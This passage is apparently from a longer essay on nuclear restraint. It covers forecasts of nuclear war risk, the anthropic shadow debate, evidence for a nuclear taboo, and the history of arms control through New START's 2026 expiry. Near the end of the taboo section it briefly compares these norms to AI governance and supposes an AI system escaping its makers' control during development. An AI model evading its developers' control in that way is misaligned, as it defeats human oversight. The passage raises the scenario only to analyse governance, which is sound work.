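*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped run. In the spring of 2024, respondents estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 10 per cent among 401 members of the public. Spread over the years to 2045, the experts' figure is about 0.25 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent.

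A nuclear attack that killed far fewer people could still end nuclear non-use, so the survey's questions about any nuclear attack before 2030 are a fairer comparison. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance to a deliberate attack and 1.3 per cent to one launched by mistake. The superforecasters gave 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. Together these come to roughly 0.4 per cent a year for the experts and 0.1 per cent for the superforecasters.

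The superforecasters' record is only a limited reason to prefer their estimate, because most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter of them at or below 1 per cent for the main question and a quarter at or above 18.5 per cent. People who gave low figures often cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, so their forecasts are partly based on that record and do not independently confirm it. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the abstract for a seminar in October 2025, reports the same two medians for a later article on the research.

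Short-range forecasts can differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, which is four million times higher.

The table compares the main estimates with the record, as if each had applied in every year since 1945.

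| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clear years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, mean | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 2% | 19% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 48% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 44% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 82% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

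The highest yearly risk in the table is 40 times the lowest, yet the record is compatible with all of them.

### Whether survivors are bound to see a clean record

The record might be even weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look back must find no such war in the record, however great the risk was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who judge risks by past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that leaves no observers. The paper concerns events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but the problem applies to nuclear war too.

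*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that rejects the idea that our own survival biases estimates of the risk, explains that the supposed bias grows as the chance of human survival falls. Suppose there was an even chance of nuclear war after 1945 and a 90 per cent chance that humanity would survive one. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no war, 45 have a war with survivors, and 5 have a war that leaves nobody. People would still exist in 95 of these histories and would look back on no nuclear war in 50 of them, so the bias raises the share only slightly, from 50 to 53 per cent.

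The figure of nine in ten may well be too pessimistic. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls it careless to describe nuclear war as an existential risk, though he considers its consequences highly uncertain. A single bomb on a single city would also have ended non-use, and nearly everyone would have survived to record it. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed do not think one attack would usually lead to 10 million deaths. If the median expert knew that a deliberate attack would happen by 2030, they would multiply that risk by four, which would raise a forecast of 5 per cent to only 20 per cent.

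The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and denies that there is a bias even for catastrophes that kill everyone. To see how this could be right, imagine 1,000 perfectly safe worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones with a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After 81 years, people remain in all the safe worlds but in only about 443 of the dangerous ones. All the survivors see a record without such a war, and 69 per cent of the inhabited worlds are safe. Someone who started with even odds of being in a safe world and updated on those 81 years in the usual way would also reach 69 per cent, without correcting for an anthropic shadow.

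A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that people were bound to find themselves in an inhabited world, so empty worlds should not count and the odds should stay at fifty-fifty. Philosophers have not settled the underlying disagreement, which is about whether one's own existence is evidence. The answer makes little practical difference for nuclear war, since so few of the likely wars would leave no survivors.

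### How low the risk would have to be

The record counts as a success for restraint only if 81 years without nuclear war were the likely outcome. The chance of that outcome was 50 per cent if the yearly risk was about 0.85 per cent, and 90 per cent if it was about 0.13 per cent. The record would be a success under the superforecasters' estimate, but under Hellman's, a nuclear war by now was slightly more likely than not. The experts' estimate lies in between. Even a very low risk would not prove restraint if Mueller is right that the superpowers had no wish to fight.

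A yearly risk well above 0.13 per cent could still reflect a great deal of restraint. If the risk would have been 5 per cent a year without fear of retaliation, and that fear cut it to 0.5 per cent, then deterrence raised the chance of 81 years without nuclear war from 1.6 per cent to 67 per cent. The remaining risk would still be higher than most people would accept.

Keeping the same system indefinitely requires a stricter standard, since even a risk of 0.13 per cent a year gives a 73 per cent chance of war over 1,000 years. Hellman suspects that most people would tolerate no more than 0.01 per cent a year, which he compares to living among 100 modern nuclear power plants, each designed to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure in any year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, he uses another report's safety criterion to derive a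 limit of 0.0005 per cent. Even the superforecasters' estimate is five times the looser limit. Years without nuclear war could not by themselves show that the world meets either limit, because about 2,300 such years would be needed just to exclude a risk above 0.13 per cent.

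## Evidence for a nuclear taboo from past decisions and surveys

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain every case of restraint. The United States could have used nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq with little risk of a nuclear response. Britain could have used them against Argentina in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. If something other than deterrence held these governments back, states may be able to restrain a dangerous technology even when one side is far ahead.

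### Taboo, tradition or lack of use

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 partly because of a taboo, a shared belief that using them first is wrong or unthinkable, whatever the enemy could do in return. This belief has to be defined separately from non-use, because otherwise every year without nuclear use would prove the taboo by definition.

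In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), T. V. Paul argues that "taboo" is too strong a word. He thinks leaders deter themselves because they understand how horrible a nuclear attack would be and expect it to ruin their country's reputation. Over time, this restraint has become a tradition, which leaders could abandon under enough pressure. Paul points out that a real taboo forbids even discussing a violation, whereas nuclear states write plans for one. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a plan for four phases of escalation that ended in general nuclear war.

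A simpler possibility is that nuclear weapons would not have been useful in these wars, in which case their non-use is not evidence of restraint.

Tannenwald tries to tell these explanations apart by looking at what leaders said in private. If the bomb was merely useless, we would expect them to have discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation, whereas under a taboo we would expect some to have called its use wrong or complained that others thought so. Such complaints also fit Paul's account, because a leader with no moral objection may still fear other people's outrage.

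### The monopoly years and Korea

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them again, or try to disarm everyone else by force as Russell had hoped. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, gives President Harry Truman some of the credit. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later kept the bombs in civilian custody on the grounds that they killed women and children and were not military weapons.

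American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence for a taboo than it looks. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary.

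The temptation to use the bomb was greater in Korea. In late 1950 Chinese troops were driving the Americans south, and the Soviet Union could do little to strike the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, Truman's senior military advisers, gave mostly practical reasons against using it. They wanted to save their small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official objected instead that even if an atomic raid achieved the same result as an ordinary one, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

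Tannenwald suspects that moral feeling influenced even the practical arguments, because officers who favoured the bomb found plenty of targets and officers who opposed it found hardly any. But the pattern could equally mean that people who thought the bomb useless found it easy to dislike. Truman did not rule out using the bomb, and in April 1951 the American commander, Matthew Ridgway, received authority to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Ridgway later wrote that using the bomb for anything short of retaliation or national survival would be "the ultimate in immorality".

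The best evidence for the taboo comes from President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who both wanted to get rid of it. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, he regarded the bomb as a cheap way to end the Korean War. In March he and Dulles agreed that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted at the same meeting that world opinion made it impossible to use the bomb for now. They were speaking privately to their own advisers, so they had little reason to invent a constraint they disliked.

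Even so, in May the National Security Council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if the truce talks failed. The talks succeeded within weeks. The minutes therefore show that Eisenhower saw the taboo as a drawback to using the bomb, but they do not show that it would have stopped him. Tannenwald concedes that luck played a part, but argues that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision to use the bomb.

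### Vietnam and the Gulf

In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by a state that had no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them. Officials did worry about drawing China into a wider war, though they disagreed about how likely this was.

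Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. In 1965 he described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional effects. The planners unanimously opposed the idea, even when he changed it so that the explosion would happen in the United States. Their opposition is hard to explain by the harm the weapons would do on the battlefield. It looks much more like a taboo, or at least a determination to keep a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

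There was also a good military case against using nuclear weapons. In 1967 a group of Pentagon science advisers, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give no decisive advantage against forces dispersed in a forest. They also concluded that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. Cohen's audience might have been less firm if the generals had been promising victory.

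Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after large anti-war protests that October. Nixon wrote that using nuclear weapons or bombing the dikes would have caused an uproar that damaged his foreign policy everywhere. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons on a concrete occasion, but Tannenwald thinks this denial is overstated. If Nixon's account is right, the taboo can restrain a leader who does not share it, as long as he needs the support of people who do.

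By the 1991 Gulf War, US officials barely discussed using nuclear weapons. When defence secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell told him not even to think about them. President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government let Iraq believe that he might. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

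Tannenwald thinks the desert in the Gulf War suited small nuclear weapons well. But Powell wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of using them, and that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division would have taken a considerable number. The United States was also about to win easily without them. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional weapons partly because decades of stigma against nuclear weapons had pushed it to develop alternatives. That may be true, but the Gulf War is still poor evidence about what an American president would do when losing.

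Nearly all these documents are American. Tannenwald acknowledges that a moral norm is relatively likely to influence an open democracy, and that other governments may observe the norm only because their partners care about it.

### What people tell survey researchers

Surveys can separate moral objections from military usefulness more cleanly than archives, because researchers can change one fact at a time. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) argues that if something is truly taboo, people should not change their minds merely because breaking it would be advantageous.

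Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a mock news story in which the president could attack an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version. When both were equally likely to work, only about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had a 45 per cent chance, about 51 per cent did. Most people treated nuclear weapons as different, but many would use them for a large enough military gain. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow, a reason that matches Paul's tradition rather than Tannenwald's taboo.

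In 2017 Sagan and Valentino tested a harsher case, an imagined war with Iran. According to Washington Monthly, they gave groups of American adults mock Associated Press articles modelled on the end of the war with Japan. In the articles, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the United States has invaded but its advance has stalled. The president can press on to Tehran, losing an expected 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing its second-largest city.

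| Attack on the city | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Share preferring it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

Support was only 11 percentage points lower for a nuclear attack than for a conventional attack that killed the same number of people. It fell by a further 8 points when the nuclear attack was twenty times deadlier, and about 60 per cent said they would approve of even that strike if the president ordered it. These Americans had some aversion to nuclear weapons but only a weak commitment to sparing civilians, the moral principle that Tannenwald puts at the core of the taboo.

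Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported in 2022 that the publics of Britain, France and Israel, like the American public, did not treat nuclear use as absolutely forbidden. Schwartz (2024) tested whether people object more when a foreign country does the bombing. American planners had expected this since 1950, when the policy paper NSC-68 predicted that doubts about the justice of a nuclear war would be proportionately greater abroad. According to Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of Schwartz's respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out. If these results hold, a government that used nuclear weapons might face less outrage from friendly publics than Dulles feared. But none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, and Schwartz did not survey people in the country being bombed.

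*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. Answers depended heavily on the context and the person, so the paper finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. This is another reason not to treat any of these percentages as fixed.

### Whether leaders would answer the same way

Critics object that survey respondents face no consequences for approving an imaginary strike. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue that the scenarios lack real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Unlike a survey respondent, a president would hear from allies and generals, know that the scenario's 90 per cent figure might be wrong, and be personally responsible for the dead.

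Some evidence suggests that people closer to power are more cautious. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and other strategic experts played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none, and their reasons included uncertainty, reputation and a cultural aversion to the weapons. These were the kind of people who advise presidents, though they might have acted differently in a real war.

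The surveys therefore do not refute the taboo among leaders, but they weaken the explanation that fear of public opinion sustains it. Eisenhower believed in 1958 that half of American opinion opposed his nuclear policy, and Nixon feared an uproar at home. A president who read today's surveys might expect most voters to forgive a nuclear strike that seemed to save American soldiers. Restraint would then depend more on the president's own conscience and on foreign governments.

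### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested whether the norm would restrain an autocrat whose war was going badly. Three days after the invasion began in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September, with his army retreating near Kharkiv, he promised to use all available means to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. Days later he claimed four more Ukrainian regions as Russian territory and said the United States had set a precedent by dropping atomic bombs on Japan.

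The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and in November 2022 the head of the CIA repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart in person. Russia's partners objected too. India's defence minister told Russia's that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons, and President Xi Jinping of China publicly opposed their use or threatened use. Russia gave up the city of Kherson that month without using a nuclear weapon. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia again used only conventional weapons.

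An optimist can say the norm held under severe pressure. China and India were not threatening to attack Russia, so fear of retaliation cannot explain any influence they had. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe China's message made a difference. But Russia badly needed both countries as customers for its oil, so Putin may have cared more about their trade than their moral opinion. That explanation is close to Paul's account, in which a bad reputation harms a state's interests.

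Pessimists doubt that the norm did much to restrain Russia. Ukrainian forces were spread along a very long front, which made them poor nuclear targets, and Washington's warning implied a strong military response. Putin may also have achieved his aims through threats alone, since fear of escalation slowed Western weapons deliveries. In November 2024 Russia loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found that the share of Russians who thought using nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified rose from 34 to 39 per cent that year.

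These readings are compatible, because a norm against using nuclear weapons can survive while a norm against threatening to use them weakens. Nobody outside the Kremlin has records of its deliberations comparable to the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings, so outsiders cannot determine how much each consideration mattered.

D'Ambruoso calls deterrence and the norm against nuclear use a double proof against it, since one might prevent it if the other failed. Both favoured restraint in Ukraine. But they are not fully independent, because a ruler about to lose everything has less reason to fear either retaliation or disgrace.

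### How the norm arose

There was no nuclear taboo in 1945. Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and most of their leaders saw the bomb as a continuation of the air raids that had already burned Tokyo. Tannenwald traces how this changed over the next fifteen to twenty years.

The United Nations helped set nuclear weapons apart in 1948, when one of its commissions defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, chemical and biological arms. The Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear weapons, had an interest in making them disreputable. In 1950 a communist-led peace council launched a petition to ban the bomb, which reportedly gathered 500 million signatures. A much broader movement followed the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, as people learned that fallout was reaching their food. By the mid-1950s most Americans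 opposed using nuclear weapons first.

The American government resisted the taboo in the 1950s. It adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like other munitions, sent thousands of small ones to Europe and hid information about radiation. Dulles argued in public that the newest weapons could spare civilians. By the end of the decade, he and Eisenhower accepted that they had failed to change people's minds. The norm therefore grew against the wishes of the strongest state, and no world government imposed it. Luck also helped. Few countries could build the bomb, which gave the norm time to take hold, and Tannenwald thinks it might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

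It is hard to know whether the norm would have formed without Hiroshima. Truman's horror seems to have come from what he had done there, and the survivors' injuries showed what radiation does to people. But Hiroshima did not produce a taboo by itself, since the mass movement against nuclear weapons came nine years later and drew on fear of fallout from tests. Visible harm to ordinary families may have mattered as much as the destruction of a distant enemy's city. States can also ban a weapon before anyone has used it on a large scale, as many did in 1899 with projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, but that ban did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

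A strongly held norm can also collapse. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares nuclear non-use with the norm against strategic bombing, which collapsed in the Second World War, and concludes that the nuclear norm is more fragile than most analysts think. Tannenwald thinks the taboo could survive one violation if other states responded firmly, but admits that even a limited nuclear attack might destroy it.

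Conditions would be less favourable for a norm about AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* argues that the sharp division between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons supports the taboo by giving enemies a stopping point they both recognise. There is no such obvious division between a dangerous AI system and a slightly weaker one. Frontier AI also changes greatly within a year, while the nuclear norm took more than a decade to form.

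The nuclear taboo is against using nuclear weapons, and it has never stopped the nuclear powers from building more of them. The American stockpile grew from about 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, as officials were starting to complain about the taboo. Like the threat of retaliation, the taboo influences a leader's decision about whether to attack, so a similar norm would come too late for an AI system that escaped its makers' control during development.

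## What arms control treaties added

The nuclear taboo did not stop governments from building more bombs. From 1963 onwards Washington and Moscow also tried arms control, or agreed limits on weapons or their use. Hobbes would have expected little from such promises, since no sovereign could punish either side for breaking them. The treaties are good evidence that rivals can bind themselves if they held both governments back, but much weaker evidence if the governments only agreed to what they already meant to do.

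### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link their capitals directly. The hotline used teletype machines, with a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft had taken off only to help a damaged American ship. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the hotline had proved useful in emergencies by 1971, when the two sides agreed to improve it with satellites. It was easy to agree on, partly because it limited no weapons and gave neither side a way to cheat.

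A ban on nuclear tests was much harder. Each side could detect explosions in the air without entering the other's territory, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, and the two governments argued for years about how many sites could be inspected.

The American figure was based on one inspection for every five unidentified events, as the American negotiator Arthur Dean explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year, which meant twelve inspections. American scientists expected more, so Washington wanted up to twenty. By late 1962, better instruments had let Dean lower the figure to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three, and seems to have believed that Dean had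 already hinted at a similar number. Dean denied it, and President Kennedy backed him in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963). Dean also objected that two or three inspections a year would in practice mean one, because the United States would never want to use up its last.

By early 1963, Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on lessons for AI agreements, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

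The number of inspections affected the chance of exposing a secret test. If 60 unexplained tremors in a year included five secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, three inspections would have a 23 per cent chance of exposing at least one test. Seven would have a 47 per cent chance, and twelve a 69 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. Even a 23 per cent chance might deter a government that feared exposure, while a sceptical senator might think 69 per cent too low.

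Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). But the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and that above all he wanted to hide how few he had (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note* on their talks of July 1962). Khrushchev later confirmed part of this in his memoirs, writing that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

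On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys saw no use in arguing, and said they would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the air, under water and in space. The three governments signed the treaty three weeks later. It covered only the tests that each side could detect without inspectors. The treaty ended the superpowers' contribution to fallout, though France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. It did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine.

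### Why inspections are hard to accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that distrust alone does not explain the shortage of arms control, because a suspected state could let inspectors in until its rival was satisfied. But an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The watcher must be likely enough to catch a violation, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. They call this the security requirement. When neither side's inspections affect its military prospects, the transparency requirement is roughly

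δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat would gain from success, k is the cost of trying, S is what the two parties together save by having an agreement, and δ is the weight they put on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

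Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 100, k is 4, S is 20 and δ is 0.9. The agreement can work if the watcher has at least a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If G, the value of success to the cheat, is 150 instead, the watcher needs about a 48 per cent chance. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance of detection would expose too much. The agreement is still possible when G is 100 but not when G is 150, even though both sides would be better off with it.

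Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between verification and security in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could easily tell whether a country was building a battleship. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Inspections could have endangered Saddam Hussein, because the office that had hidden the programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

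The theory fits the test ban well, but Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two later negotiations is less conclusive. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile and bomber forces, but in 1972 they signed a fairly similar agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had come into use in between. In their appendix, however, they acknowledge another reason for the failure: a freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, so it might have been readier to sign even without better satellites.

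### From SALT to New START

The main treaties went from limiting what satellites could count to limiting what only inspectors could check.

| Agreement | In force | Main limit on each side | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 onwards | No nuclear tests in the air, under water or in space | Each side's own sensors |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
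| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and shared data |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, shared data and up to 18 inspections a year |

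The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One of them, the interim agreement, limited silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could see those but could not reliably count missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides later fitted several to each.

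The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. In signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union chose to keep the mutual vulnerability that MAD requires, and each had less reason to build extra missiles to get through the other's defences. This reasoning was not obvious to everyone. When McNamara proposed such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant at the idea that defending one's country could be wrong.

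The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles carried on trucks, which could move at night and escape satellites. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was to post inspectors at a single production plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile changed its mind about inspections, having decided that its generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. But this change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was changing much of Soviet foreign policy at the same time. Vaynman's later book gives domestic change a larger role. According to the summary in New Books Network's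 *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, applied intrusive checks to the long-range weapons at the centre of both arsenals. Under New START, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile of their choice, while covers hid the warheads' design.

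### Whether the treaties caused restraint

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's nuclear warheads at about 70,300 at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall took place in the 1990s, although officials often credit arms control agreements.

The dates do not support giving the treaties most of the credit. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before any treaty limited missile numbers. The Soviet stockpile more than doubled in the fourteen years after 1972, which SALT did not forbid. The American stockpile had already halved between 1986 and December 1994, when START took effect. START also required the two sides to destroy launchers, not warheads.

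Some of the deepest cuts involved no treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made a similar promise the following week. Neither side had a right to inspect the other. The end of the Cold War explains these cuts better than any treaty does, though the START talks may have made it easier for each side to believe the other. Russia still has an estimated 1,794 short-range warheads, and without inspections outsiders cannot be sure how fully it kept Gorbachev's promise.

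The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control works only between states that are unlikely to fight and so do not need it, because states that might fight each other will not give up weapons they may want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a similar case and adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. But a survey of past agreements in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow, for example, while American planes were bombing the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam.

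The ABM Treaty is probably the best candidate for a treaty that changed what states did. Both superpowers were building missile defences when they signed it, and Kosygin's reaction suggests that Soviet leaders had needed persuading. But the treaty may not have been the only cause of restraint. The United States finished its one permitted site and closed it within months because it was expensive and could not stop a large attack. Since leaving the treaty in 2002, the United States has deployed 44 long-range interceptors. That is fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed, though the treaty would have prohibited them because they are meant to defend the whole country.

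Treaties also gave each side information about the other's forces, which can restrain an arms race even if the limits are loose. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, told Khrushchev in 1962 that Soviet secrecy hurt the Soviet Union because it led the American military to prepare for threats that might not exist. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits, so planners on both sides had less need to assume the worst.

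It is much harder to say whether any of these agreements helped prevent nuclear war. The worst crisis came before the first treaty, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 came after several. No state used nuclear weapons in war throughout this period. The hotline most directly addressed the danger of war by mistake, and it was also the easiest agreement to make.

### After New START

New START was failing well before it ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the two governments stopped exchanging data, though both said they would keep to the numerical limits. Those promises suggest that neither government was eager to exceed the limits, at least for a time.

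New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). Days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). After those six months, Kommersant's source described no dialogue between them. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

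Russia also wants any new limits to take account of NATO's combined arsenal, according to *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Britain and France have about 595 warheads between them and China has about 620, so each side is asking for roughly the same number to be added to the other's total. But China is still expanding its arsenal, and none of the three countries has agreed to be counted. In November, Russian state media reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but the report, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), mentions no new limits.

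The United States is pursuing a large missile defence system called Golden Dome, which it announced a year before New START expired. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal. Both former treaty partners could also expand their arsenals quickly without building new missiles. Russia could put more warheads on each of its missiles, and the United States could do the same or reactivate empty launchers (The Washington Times, 2026).

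The latest counts are from the start of 2026, a few weeks before the treaty expired, so they cannot show whether either side has begun to do this. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, puts the number of deployed warheads worldwide at 4,012. Future estimates will be less certain, because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads are on the missiles inside them.

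## Whether the nuclear order already had a partial world government

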